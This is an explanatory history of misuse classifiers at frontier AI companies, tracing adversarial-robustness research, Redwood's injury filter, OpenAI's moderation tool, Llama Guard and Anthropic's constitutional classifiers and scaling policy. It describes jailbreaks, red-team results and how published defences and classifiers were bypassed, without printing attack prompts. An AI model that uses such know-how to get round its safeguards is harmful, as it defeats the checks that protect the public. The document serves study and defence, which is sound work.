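# From Jailbreak-Robustness Research to Deployed Misuse Classifiers at Frontier AI Companies

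## What misuse classifiers do, and when the delay starts and ends

A misuse classifier is a program that reads what users send to an AI model, what the model writes back, or both, and flags or blocks content that could help someone do serious harm. It may be a separate language model or a small component of the main one. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, use these classifiers mainly to keep their chatbots from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and more recently with cyberattacks. Researchers have worked since 2013 on making machine-learning systems resist deliberate manipulation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first frontier model with classifiers built to withstand determined attempts to get help with weapons.

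Developers need classifiers because of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works reliably on most harmful questions in a domain, so anyone who has it can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards. To find such weaknesses early, companies commission red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat a system's safeguards, sometimes for cash prizes.

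### One harmful request, layer by layer

The oldest safeguard against a chatbot helping a user with a step in making a biological weapon is in the model itself, and comes from refusal training. The developer shows the model examples of declined requests, or rewards it for declining, until it turns down harmful requests by default. This stops someone who simply asks, but it often fails against someone persistent because, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, the training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying ability in place. Anthropic acknowledged in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that publicly known universal jailbreaks got past the refusals of most models at the time. Training a model harder against these jailbreaks may also make it start to decline ordinary medical questions.

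An input classifier scores the prompt before the model begins its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one. The company writes a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model then generates many prompts and answers of both kinds, and the classifier learns from them. The classifier can block a request whose wording reveals its purpose before the model writes anything, but it can miss prompts that look harmless until the model answers.

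The answer reaches the user as a stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), so a check that waited for the last token would come too late. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their output classifier to classify unfinished text. Each training example is a complete answer with a label *y*, which equals 1 if the answer as a whole is harmful. After every token *k*, the classifier estimates *p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁…*t*ₖ), the probability that the finished answer will be harmful given the tokens so far. Training penalises the error at every *k*, which pushes the classifier to predict early whether an answer will be harmful. When deployed, the system halts the stream as soon as the estimate passes a set threshold. Because it cannot reverse a halt, the outcome depends on the highest estimate so far, and the researchers got better results when they trained on this running maximum.

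An output check can still fail because of a software error. In an early test of Anthropic's system, one such error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. A deeper problem is that some answers look harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. They also used activation probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations instead of its text and take very little compute to run.

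Some harmful exchanges will still get past the real-time classifiers, and offline monitors review the logs afterwards. With no user waiting, a company can use slower and more powerful classifiers at this stage, and they perform better than the real-time ones, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). By then the user has the answer, but within the privacy limits on keeping logs, the company can learn which jailbreaks are in circulation and how often it blocks harmless users. It can then retrain its classifiers. In one trial, Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to make a new classifier from variations on recent attacks and one to two hours to evaluate it, though getting it into production could take days more.

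The last layer deals with the user who made the request. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a system in which a blocked answer triggers an automated review, human reviewers step in where needed, and the company may suspend the account or, in egregious cases, notify the police. People judge ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow. An OpenAI official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) said the standard should be "near perfection", with human monitoring quick enough to prevent harm when automated detection misses something. Suspension cannot take back information the user already has, and it does little against someone who can open another account.

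Every safeguard described here except refusal training runs on the company's own servers, so none of those safeguards offers protection once someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the developer publishes them. Companies also exempt some vetted customers, such as biology laboratories, from the blocking classifiers, and someone who gained access to one of those accounts would face fewer obstacles.

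### Why a weapons project needs more than one answer

Misuse classifiers target a much narrower category than "harmful content". When Anthropic announced its new weapons safeguards in 2025, it said they were not meant to stop users from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, or to defend against non-universal jailbreaks.

Sharma and colleagues argued that a model gives a non-expert serious help only if its answers are reliable (because a novice cannot check them), cover the vast majority of the questions that come up, and are specific enough to act on. Anthropic expects a would-be attacker to need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. For example, if a project depends on thirty answers, and each independently has an 80% chance of being right, all thirty would be right about once in 800 attempts. A trick that works on one question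 therefore barely helps, while a universal jailbreak helps a great deal if it leaves the model's abilities intact. Many jailbreaks make the model's answers noticeably worse.

Long projects also give the defender more chances. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarises OpenAI's threat modelling. That modelling points to the same weeks or months of sustained questioning, which makes it feasible to detect the misuse and intervene.

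Much depends on this picture, which comes from consultations with biosecurity experts. Anthropic withholds the details of those consultations. The company acknowledged that a user might get a good plan in one short session and carry it out without the model. It left that case out of its main analysis, reasoning that anyone with weeks to spend would gain far more from continuing advice. That seems sensible, but it is a judgement about a risk that Anthropic itself calls "not yet empirically established".

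The narrow focus shows up in testing. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics.

### Why 99.9% accuracy may not be enough

A false positive is a harmless exchange that a classifier wrongly flags or blocks. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is harmless, so whether a company can use a classifier depends largely on how many false positives it produces. If 10 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 9 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones.

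| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | about 1,009 | about 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 flags are right, or 0.9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure:

P(harmful | flag) = (0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.009

In a paper this classifier would look superb, since it sorts 99.9% of conversations correctly. A program that never flags anything would score 99.999%.

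*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem in computer security. Its hypothetical example is a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, about 20 of which belong to real break-ins. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real even if the detector misses nothing, and Axelsson expected that the person on duty would have stopped caring by that point. In the chatbot example, catching all 10 harmful conversations instead of 9 raises the share of correct flags only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold raises it to 47%.

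The harm from these errors depends on what happens after a flag. If flagged conversations go to a human reviewer, the reviewer reads more than a hundred harmless ones for every harmful one. If a flag suspends the account, the company suspends about a thousand innocent customers for every nine guilty ones. Blocking a single answer is milder, but even if only one in a thousand is wrongly blocked, the errors fall unevenly and may affect a virologist every day and a poet never. In the retraining trial mentioned above, Anthropic recorded false positives on 17.9% of a set of graduate-level biology questions before retraining and 21.5% after.

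Anthropic's system shows how hard it is to say what counts as usable. Its first prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, but the company acknowledged that it refused too many harmless queries and cost too much to run to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then reported a version that they called viable, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million conversations, and computing cost by 23.7%. But a year later, Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, said that the extra refusals and computing cost had limited the system's viability.

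One remedy is to make the consequences of a flag less drastic. Cunningham and colleagues tried screening all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute, which passed about a tenth of the traffic to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing it. Counting flags per user also helps, because a weapons project needs many conversations and a single flag means little. The virologist will also collect flags, though, which is one reason for the exemptions. A company can also accept more false positives. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, blocking more benign cybersecurity requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

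### Choosing the start and the end

Companies have tied their strongest safeguards to safety frameworks, which are published policies on the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Many frameworks use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found thresholds in nine of them. The relevant threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), is the ability to give significant help with CBRN weapons to people with a basic scientific or technical education. A model needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the RSP's stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, if it reaches that threshold or if Anthropic cannot show that it is well short of it.

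The length of the delay depends on where the count starts. The earliest possible start is 2013, when the first research on adversarial robustness appeared. Anthropic traced jailbreaks to attacks that researchers described in that era. Counting from then measures how long the field took to produce something a company could deploy, but nobody had a capable chatbot to protect at the time. The first chatbot jailbreaks are a fairer start for judging how companies responded to a visible failure in their own products, though a failure can be visible before it is dangerous.

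The first threshold commitment, in the RSP of September 2023, is a suitable start date for a different question, how long a company took to do what it had promised. Anthropic knew the state of the problem at that point, and later wrote that universal jailbreaks were then "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use". The latest candidate start date, the first paper on the method Anthropic later deployed, measures only the step from research to product. It also makes Anthropic look faster than it was, because the prototype and its two-month bounty programme came before the paper.

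The length of the delay also depends on which filter marks its end. If any filter counts, the delay ends early, because the RSP's baseline standard, ASL-2, already called for automated detection and enforcement alongside refusal training. But ASL-2 did not require anyone to show that the filters would hold up against a persistent attacker. ASL-3 requires the company to make the model robust to persistent attempts at misuse and to support that claim with red-teaming. Since the delay begins with research on robustness, a blocking classifier tested against determined attackers is a better end point, and Claude Opus 4 is the usual marker for it. That choice is open to some argument, since OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it had already put early versions of its own safeguards, including blocking monitors, on models such as o3.

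Safeguards that have been tested can still be broken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that attackers still succeeded at a high rate despite developers' progress, and Davies said in December 2025 that the UK team had jailbroken every model it had tried.

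## 2013 to 2022: adversarial-robustness research before chatbots

Before chatbots, most research on adversarial robustness dealt with image classifiers and aimed to prevent wrong labels. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered pictures that a leading classifier had labelled correctly, changing each one so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The classifier then gave whatever label the researchers had chosen, and in one set of pictures it labelled every object an ostrich. The researchers called the altered inputs adversarial examples and were able to make them for every network and image they tried.

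On a standard set of handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the images correctly after random noise had made them nearly unreadable to people, but far smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. A network could therefore score very well on ordinary test images and still fail on every image that someone chose to attack. Many altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker might not need access to the target system.

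Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave roughly like weighted sums of their inputs. If an attacker can shift each of *n* pixels by at most ε, and the weights have an average size of *m*, the sum can change by as much as ε*mn*. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes visibly.

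The same researchers made one remedy, adversarial training, practical. The developer keeps generating new adversarial examples as the network learns and adds them, correctly labelled, to the training data. On the digits, this cut the error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the images it still got wrong was high, at 81.4%, so its confidence was little help in spotting errors.

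### Training against the worst allowed change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated adversarial training as a precise problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and *D* is the distribution of images and labels that the network will face. The attacker's change to the image is δ, and *S* is the set of allowed changes. The network's weights are θ. The loss *L* rises as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over images. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the allowed change to each image that produces the highest loss. In the outer part, training looks for the weights that make the average of these losses as low as possible. If that average came close to zero, almost no allowed change would fool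 the network, whatever method the attacker used.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a search that takes several small steps, and trained networks on the images it found. When they instead used a one-step search, which needs less computation, and allowed fairly large changes to the images, the networks learned to handle that search but had no resistance to the multi-step one. Small networks trained against the multi-step search learned nothing useful.

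Their main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried (its robust accuracy). With ordinary training, the same design had reached a clean accuracy of 95.2%, so the robust version made about eight more mistakes per hundred unaltered images.

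Defenses have improved since then, but slowly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks defended models under a standard set of attacks. In May 2026, the top model in its CIFAR-10 table came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table below compares that model with an ordinary network and with Mądry's model, which RobustBench retested.

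| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry's adversarial training (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% for a different model, which RobustBench's own table lists at 73.10%. Either way, the best defence fails on about a quarter of attacked images, in a task with only ten possible answers. A perfect score is out of reach because some altered images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human performance also levels off near 90%, and that models would need an impractical amount of computing to reach that level.

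Defended models lose more clean accuracy than the table shows, since the best ordinary classifiers now get 99.5% on CIFAR-10. Bunzel compared 186 defended models with the best ordinary ones and found that every defended model had lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, the most robust model had a clean accuracy of 78.8%, against 91.0% for the best ordinary model. Its robust accuracy was 62.1%, even though the attacker could make changes only half as large as on CIFAR-10.

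Whether robustness is worth the lower accuracy on ordinary images depends on how common attacks are. According to the table, Mądry's model makes fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary network only if at least 15% of the images come from an attacker. For the 2024 model, the break-even point is about 1.5%, or about 7% when compared with a classifier that is 99.5% accurate on ordinary images but fails on every attacked one. These calculations count all mistakes equally, and someone who feared one kind of attack far more than an ordinary error would accept a lower figure. Still, most companies running an image classifier in those years had little reason to accept the lower accuracy.

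### The record of broken defences

Adversarial training required a lot of computation, and researchers proposed many alternatives. Some cleaned up the image before classifying it, some added randomness, and some used a detector to flag suspicious inputs, which is the nearest thing in this literature to a misuse classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers and got past all ten. Many of the detectors missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detectors.

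A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences just accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested the nine that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system but had no mathematical proof. They broke six completely and one partially.

The standard automated tests search for adversarial examples by following the network's gradient, which indicates how the error would change if each pixel changed a little. All seven defences made the gradient missing, random or useless, in some cases without their designers realising it, so the tests found no adversarial examples even though they still existed. Under better tests, four of the seven had an accuracy of 0%, two were below 10%, and one kept 55%. The two defences that left the gradient usable both used adversarial training,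 and Mądry's had an accuracy of 47%, about what its designers had reported.

Researchers working on attacks and defences then agreed on how to test defences. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Mądry and Goodfellow, asked anyone proposing a defence to state a threat model describing what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They recommended assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, an old principle in cryptography. Above all, they asked for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defence. They argued that existing attacks suit existing defences and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength.

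The group also insisted on judging a defence by its worst case. Random testing can miss a rare failure that an attacker would deliberately search for. For example, a system that fails once in a billion tries has a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, which no number of failed attacks can prove.

Researchers found these rules hard to follow. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the further defences they examined, even though the designers of each had published their own evaluation. RobustBench was partly a response to this. *RobustBench* reports that its standard attacks gave more accurate results than the original papers for almost every defence. Three defences from 2019 and 2020 had a clean accuracy of around 90% but turned out to have a robust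 accuracy below 0.3%. A company that wanted to use a newly published defence in those years could not rely much on the robustness figure in the paper.

### Would a real attacker bother with small changes?

Even a defence that passed such tests might have protected against methods that real attackers had no need to use. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes too small to see, and found no compelling case. Researchers' favourite example was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind can blow them down.

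The attackers they did find worked under looser limits. Spammers write their messages from scratch. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate it. In both cases the content still has to serve its purpose, but it doesn't have to look like an original. Similarly, a user who wants weapons advice from a chatbot can write anything, as long as the answer is useful.

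Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker who can submit any picture may not need to alter one. The attacker can try ordinary pictures until the classifier makes a mistake, and adversarial training usually makes such mistakes more common. Finally, the researchers tested Mądry's digit classifier, which nobody had broken under the attack rules it was designed to withstand, using changes that were easy to see but left the digit readable. One kind of change reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another, which required no knowledge of the model, caused an error after a median of six attempts.

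The same paper, which Goodfellow co-wrote, contains part of the reply. He and his colleagues had chosen small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that a solution would extend to harder problems. If no colour value may move by more than 8, the altered image almost always shows the same object, so a computer can score the answer without a person checking the image. Carlini and colleagues added that a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom, which makes the toy problem a sensible place to start.

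This is a good reason to have chosen the problem but a weaker reason to have stayed with it for so long. Exact rules let Athalye and colleagues prove that six defences had failed by the standards their own papers had set. But Gilmer and colleagues had already reported in 2018 that the best solutions did not seem to work against other kinds of attack, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists the same limitation in its review of defences.

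Companies used machine learning against real attackers in this period, for example to detect malware. According to Gilmer and colleagues, they often assumed that a motivated attacker could fool the detector, and used it to catch unsophisticated attackers or to help human analysts sort suspicious files. A filter that sometimes fails can still be worth having if each failure does limited harm, but that reasoning does not work for a filter meant to block weapons advice, where one failure might be a disaster.

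### Redwood's filter for violent stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the case where even one failure is unacceptable. In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) described a system much like a modern misuse classifier. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second, smaller model read the result and rejected it if the new sentence introduced an injury to a character. Injuries stood in for catastrophes because people without special training could recognise them. Attackers could change as much of the text as they wanted.

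The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 story excerpts that contractors had labelled. It then ran three rounds of adversarial training, retraining the classifier after each round. In the first, contractors wrote violent passages that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, a language model paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors rewrote passages with software that helped them find the classifier's mistakes. The rounds produced about 19,000 new examples.

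They set the filter very cautiously, to reject any sentence that scored above about 0.2% on a scale where 100% means certain injury. The final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 violent excerpts, or less than 0.1%, in a fresh set of 100,033 excerpts that nobody had tampered with. It had also missed 2 before any adversarial training and 3 after the first round, so this test could not show whether the extra training had helped.

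At this strict setting, the final classifier rejected 24.5% of harmless excerpts, or roughly 24,000, while correctly rejecting 2,445 harmful ones. The false positives hardly mattered in this task, because the first model could write another sentence and human judges liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot company can tolerate far fewer false positives, since a user whose harmless question keeps triggering the filter gets no answer. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that their strict setting might not work for open-ended tasks.

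The benefit of adversarial training appeared only when people tried to beat the filter. The team measured how long contractors took, on average, to find a violent passage that got through:

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the software tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The last figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67 minutes), but the improvement is clear. The passages that got through also tended to be milder. In a sample of ten that got past the final classifier, the worst only implied that a character's father had already died.

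Even so, a 44-minute search would do little to stop an attacker willing to spend a week. The contractors' results probably also overstate the filter's reliability, because the researchers used the same tool with different strategies and found passages with direct injuries that it missed. The classifier had 304 million parameters, which was small even for 2022, and the team expected a larger one to do much better. They did not expect size alone to solve the problem, since the best models at the time still failed to understand many things that people understand.

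### What carried over to language models

This research's most useful legacy was its way of testing, which was to judge each defence by the best attack anyone found. Anthropic and others later red-teamed their weapons classifiers in the same spirit. Work on defences for language models has often been less strict. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers used adaptive attacks to break twelve well-known defences, fully or substantially. They criticised the many developers who now test against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, and judged adaptive testing to be in a worse state than a decade earlier.

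Ziegler and colleagues counted even one violent sentence as a failure. Anthropic later used a narrower form of this worst-case standard, aiming to stop only universal jailbreaks. That is much easier to meet, and it is hard to see how a company could have released anything under the older standard.

The limit on the size of a change had no real equivalent in text. A small enough change to a picture leaves the object the same, but changing one word can turn a harmless question into a dangerous one, and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing. Nobody knows how to write down *S*, the set of changes to defend against in Mądry's formula. People also disagree about which answers are harmful, so even the correct label *y* is disputed. *Position* (2025), a critique of the field's move to language models, argues more broadly that the field's problems have become less clearly defined,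 harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

Certified defences depended on the same idea of distance. They come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer. Even for images, according to the review in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the proof typically doesn't cover all changes too small for people to notice, and these defences require substantial computation. Such a proof is of little use against a jailbreak written from scratch. A company can report how many hours skilled people spent attacking its classifier and what they got out of it, but it cannot prove that later attacks will fail.

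## 2022 to 2024: chatbot jailbreaks, early filters and the first capability thresholds

In August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI gave developers free use of misuse classifiers that check text for sexual, hateful or violent content and for the promotion of self-harm (*New and improved content moderation tooling*). When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it used this service to "warn or block certain types of unsafe content", and told users to expect it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. It also acknowledged that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions. Users were sharing jailbreaks within days of the launch.

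By the end of 2022, a leading company already had a chatbot with refusal training and a classifier around it, roughly the arrangement Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The two systems differed in what the classifier looked for and how hard people had tried to beat it.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's filter as a small GPT model that gave each text eight scores. Five were for broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and three were for especially severe content, such as sexual content involving minors. None was for weapons, so a politely worded question about a pathogen would not have fallen under any of the eight, even if the answer was dangerous.

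The team spent much of its effort finding examples to train the classifier on. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. The researchers therefore used the current version of the classifier to help choose which texts people should label next. They picked some texts at random, some rated as probably harmful, and some with uncertain ratings. In one experiment, about 40% of the texts chosen this way broke a rule, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random.

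This only works if the traffic contains some harmful examples. Where it had too few, the team generated them with GPT-3. On hateful content, adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the public training data raised the classifier's score on real traffic from 0.417 to 0.551. Adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic then raised it to 0.843. A company building a weapons filter would have very little real traffic about weapons to train on, and Anthropic later relied on synthetic examples for its own weapons filter.

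These scores combine precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful texts that are flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harmful texts but usually produces more false positives. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of harmful texts in the test set. On public text, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.97 for sexual content, 0.80 for hate, 0.74 for violence and 0.62 for harassment. Perspective, an older tool for moderating online comments, scored lower on all four, although its categories do not match OpenAI's exactly.

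Markov and colleagues wrote that the classifier was "not strong at handling typos and adversarial inputs". OpenAI staff red-teamed each new version before release, but the problems they reported were false positives. The classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing a hash sign, and it confused a racist sentence with one about black cats. The team called this in-house testing unscalable and planned to improve it with tools inspired by Redwood's, which had appeared three months earlier. They also suggested that content classifiers might eventually give very capable AI systems the high-stakes reliability that Redwood was after. So OpenAI knew of Redwood's more demanding standard in 2022, but it had built its filter for a job in which a missed insult does little harm.

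### Meta's Llama Guard

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* showed that software could automatically find ways past refusal training, and that these often worked on other companies' models too. A few weeks later, hackers at the DEF CON security conference spent a weekend trying to make chatbots produce forbidden content. Lilian Weng of OpenAI, who had co-written the moderation paper, told a reporter, "We can't build a system that is 100% bullet-proof from the beginning", according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*. OpenAI planned to learn from the mistakes people found.

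That December, Meta released a filter designed for chatbots. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) argued that existing moderation tools suited online comments better than conversations with an AI, because they did not distinguish a user asking for something harmful from a model supplying it. Llama Guard, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, judges the two separately. It reads a list of forbidden categories along with the conversation, then answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the category. A developer can change the rules by editing the list.

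To train Llama Guard, Meta took users' opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness and had one of its own models answer them, sometimes helpfully and sometimes with a refusal. Meta's in-house red team labelled the resulting 13,997 pairs of prompts and answers. Meta trained Llama Guard on three quarters of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Training took 500 steps on one machine with eight graphics processors, so by the end of 2023 a basic filter could be made with little computing power.

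One of the six categories covered guns and illegal weapons, including chemical weapons and biological agents. It contained only 166 prompts, which would leave about 125 for training across firearms, explosives and the other weapons in the category. The table gives the AUPRC of Llama Guard and two older tools.

| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's tool | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts, all categories | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
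| Meta's answers, all categories | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| Meta's prompts, weapons only | 0.798 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| Meta's answers, weapons only | 0.716 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat (real conversations) | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The older tools did badly on weapons because they had no category for them, so those rows reflect missing coverage more than poor quality. Llama Guard itself scored much lower on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations that other researchers had labelled by different rules.

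The high scores in the first two rows also depend on the test data, in which nearly half the prompts were harmful. If a classifier catches 90% of the harmful prompts in such a set and 90% of its flags are correct, it wrongly flags about 9% of the harmless prompts. With 10 harmful conversations in a million, as in the earlier base-rate example, the same error rates would produce 9 correct flags and more than 90,000 wrong ones. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline requests than Meta's data, so the false-positive rate would be lower, but it would have to fall almost a hundredfold to match even the 0.1% in that example.

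Inan and colleagues warned that attackers might be able to manipulate or bypass Llama Guard. They hired outside contractors to test whether anyone could misuse the filter itself as a chatbot, but reported no test of how long it would withstand attempts to get harmful content past it. Meta also published the weights, which let any developer use the filter and any attacker practise on a private copy.

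### The classifier already running on Claude

Anthropic had a filter aimed at biological misuse almost two years before Claude Opus 4. *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (July 2023) reported that classifier-based filters could make it harder for an attacker to collect the many connected, expert-level pieces of information needed to do harm. Anthropic had already put these filters on its public model, and it worried that the danger might become real within two or three years.

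Two months later, Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's list of existing safeguards included "a classifier model to identify harmful user prompts and model completions", used on Anthropic's website, on its developer service and at the companies that distributed its models. Anthropic counted the classifier as part of ASL-2, the baseline that then applied to Claude 2.

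Anthropic therefore had the right kind of component in place in 2023, applied to roughly the right subject. But a filter can "identify" a harmful answer without necessarily stopping it before the user reads it, and ASL-2 set no standard for how much effort an attacker should need. Anthropic later admitted that almost anyone could easily use universal jailbreaks at that time, which suggests that the filter did little against people who had one. The filter may still have stopped careless users, and it gave the company some practice in running classifiers on live traffic.

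### What Anthropic promised in September 2023

The same policy introduced the stronger standard, ASL-3. A model would need it if access to the model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if the model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

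Refusal training could not keep a model below this threshold. Anthropic reasoned that anyone who stole the weights could almost certainly remove the refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost, so it would judge a model by its underlying knowledge and capabilities. It would consider safeguards only at the next stage, when deciding whether it could release a model that had reached the threshold.

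Before releasing such a model, Anthropic had to put the complete system, with its safeguards on, through a red-teaming test by world-class experts working with people skilled at prompting. The system passed only if they could not get information at a level of "sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail, and frequency" that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expected the test to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject, whereas Redwood's contractors had needed 44 minutes on average to beat its final filter. Including "frequency" in the standard allowed for an occasional success, which anticipates Anthropic's later decision to concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

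The company also had to use classifiers "or similar technologies" to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse, and to ensure that prompts and answers were kept for at least 30 days. This commitment did not require a classifier to block answers in real time, so Anthropic could have met it by reviewing logs and closing accounts. But the red-teaming test made blocking hard to avoid, because an expert who got the information had succeeded even if the account was later closed.

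If someone discovered a jailbreak that could enable a catastrophe, Anthropic would have to fix it within a maximum response time. It suggested setting this limit at half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. For example, if an attacker would need eight weeks to use the model's help, the company would have four weeks to fix the system.

Anthropic expected these requirements to be hard to meet and thought they might start to bind "in the next year or two". It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 twenty months later, within that period. It also committed to pausing training or delaying a release whenever it could not meet the standard a model required, and to managing its finances so that it could afford to do so. The policy allowed substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards disaster.

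Anthropic stated that its new commitment on detection covered only ASL-3 models and meant no change for Claude 2 or its other products at the time. A capability threshold sets the point at which a company must have a safeguard, but it also gives the company a reason to wait until then. A later section covers whether the thresholds sped up or delayed the deployment of safeguards.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

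Anthropic developed its policy with help from ARC Evals, now called METR, which published a general outline for such policies a few days later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* notes that OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a framework that had a similar structure.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined low, medium, high and critical risk levels for models in each of four areas. A model reached "high" for CBRN weapons if it could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course, create a threat, or enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI would rate each model with and without safeguards, and release it only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower.

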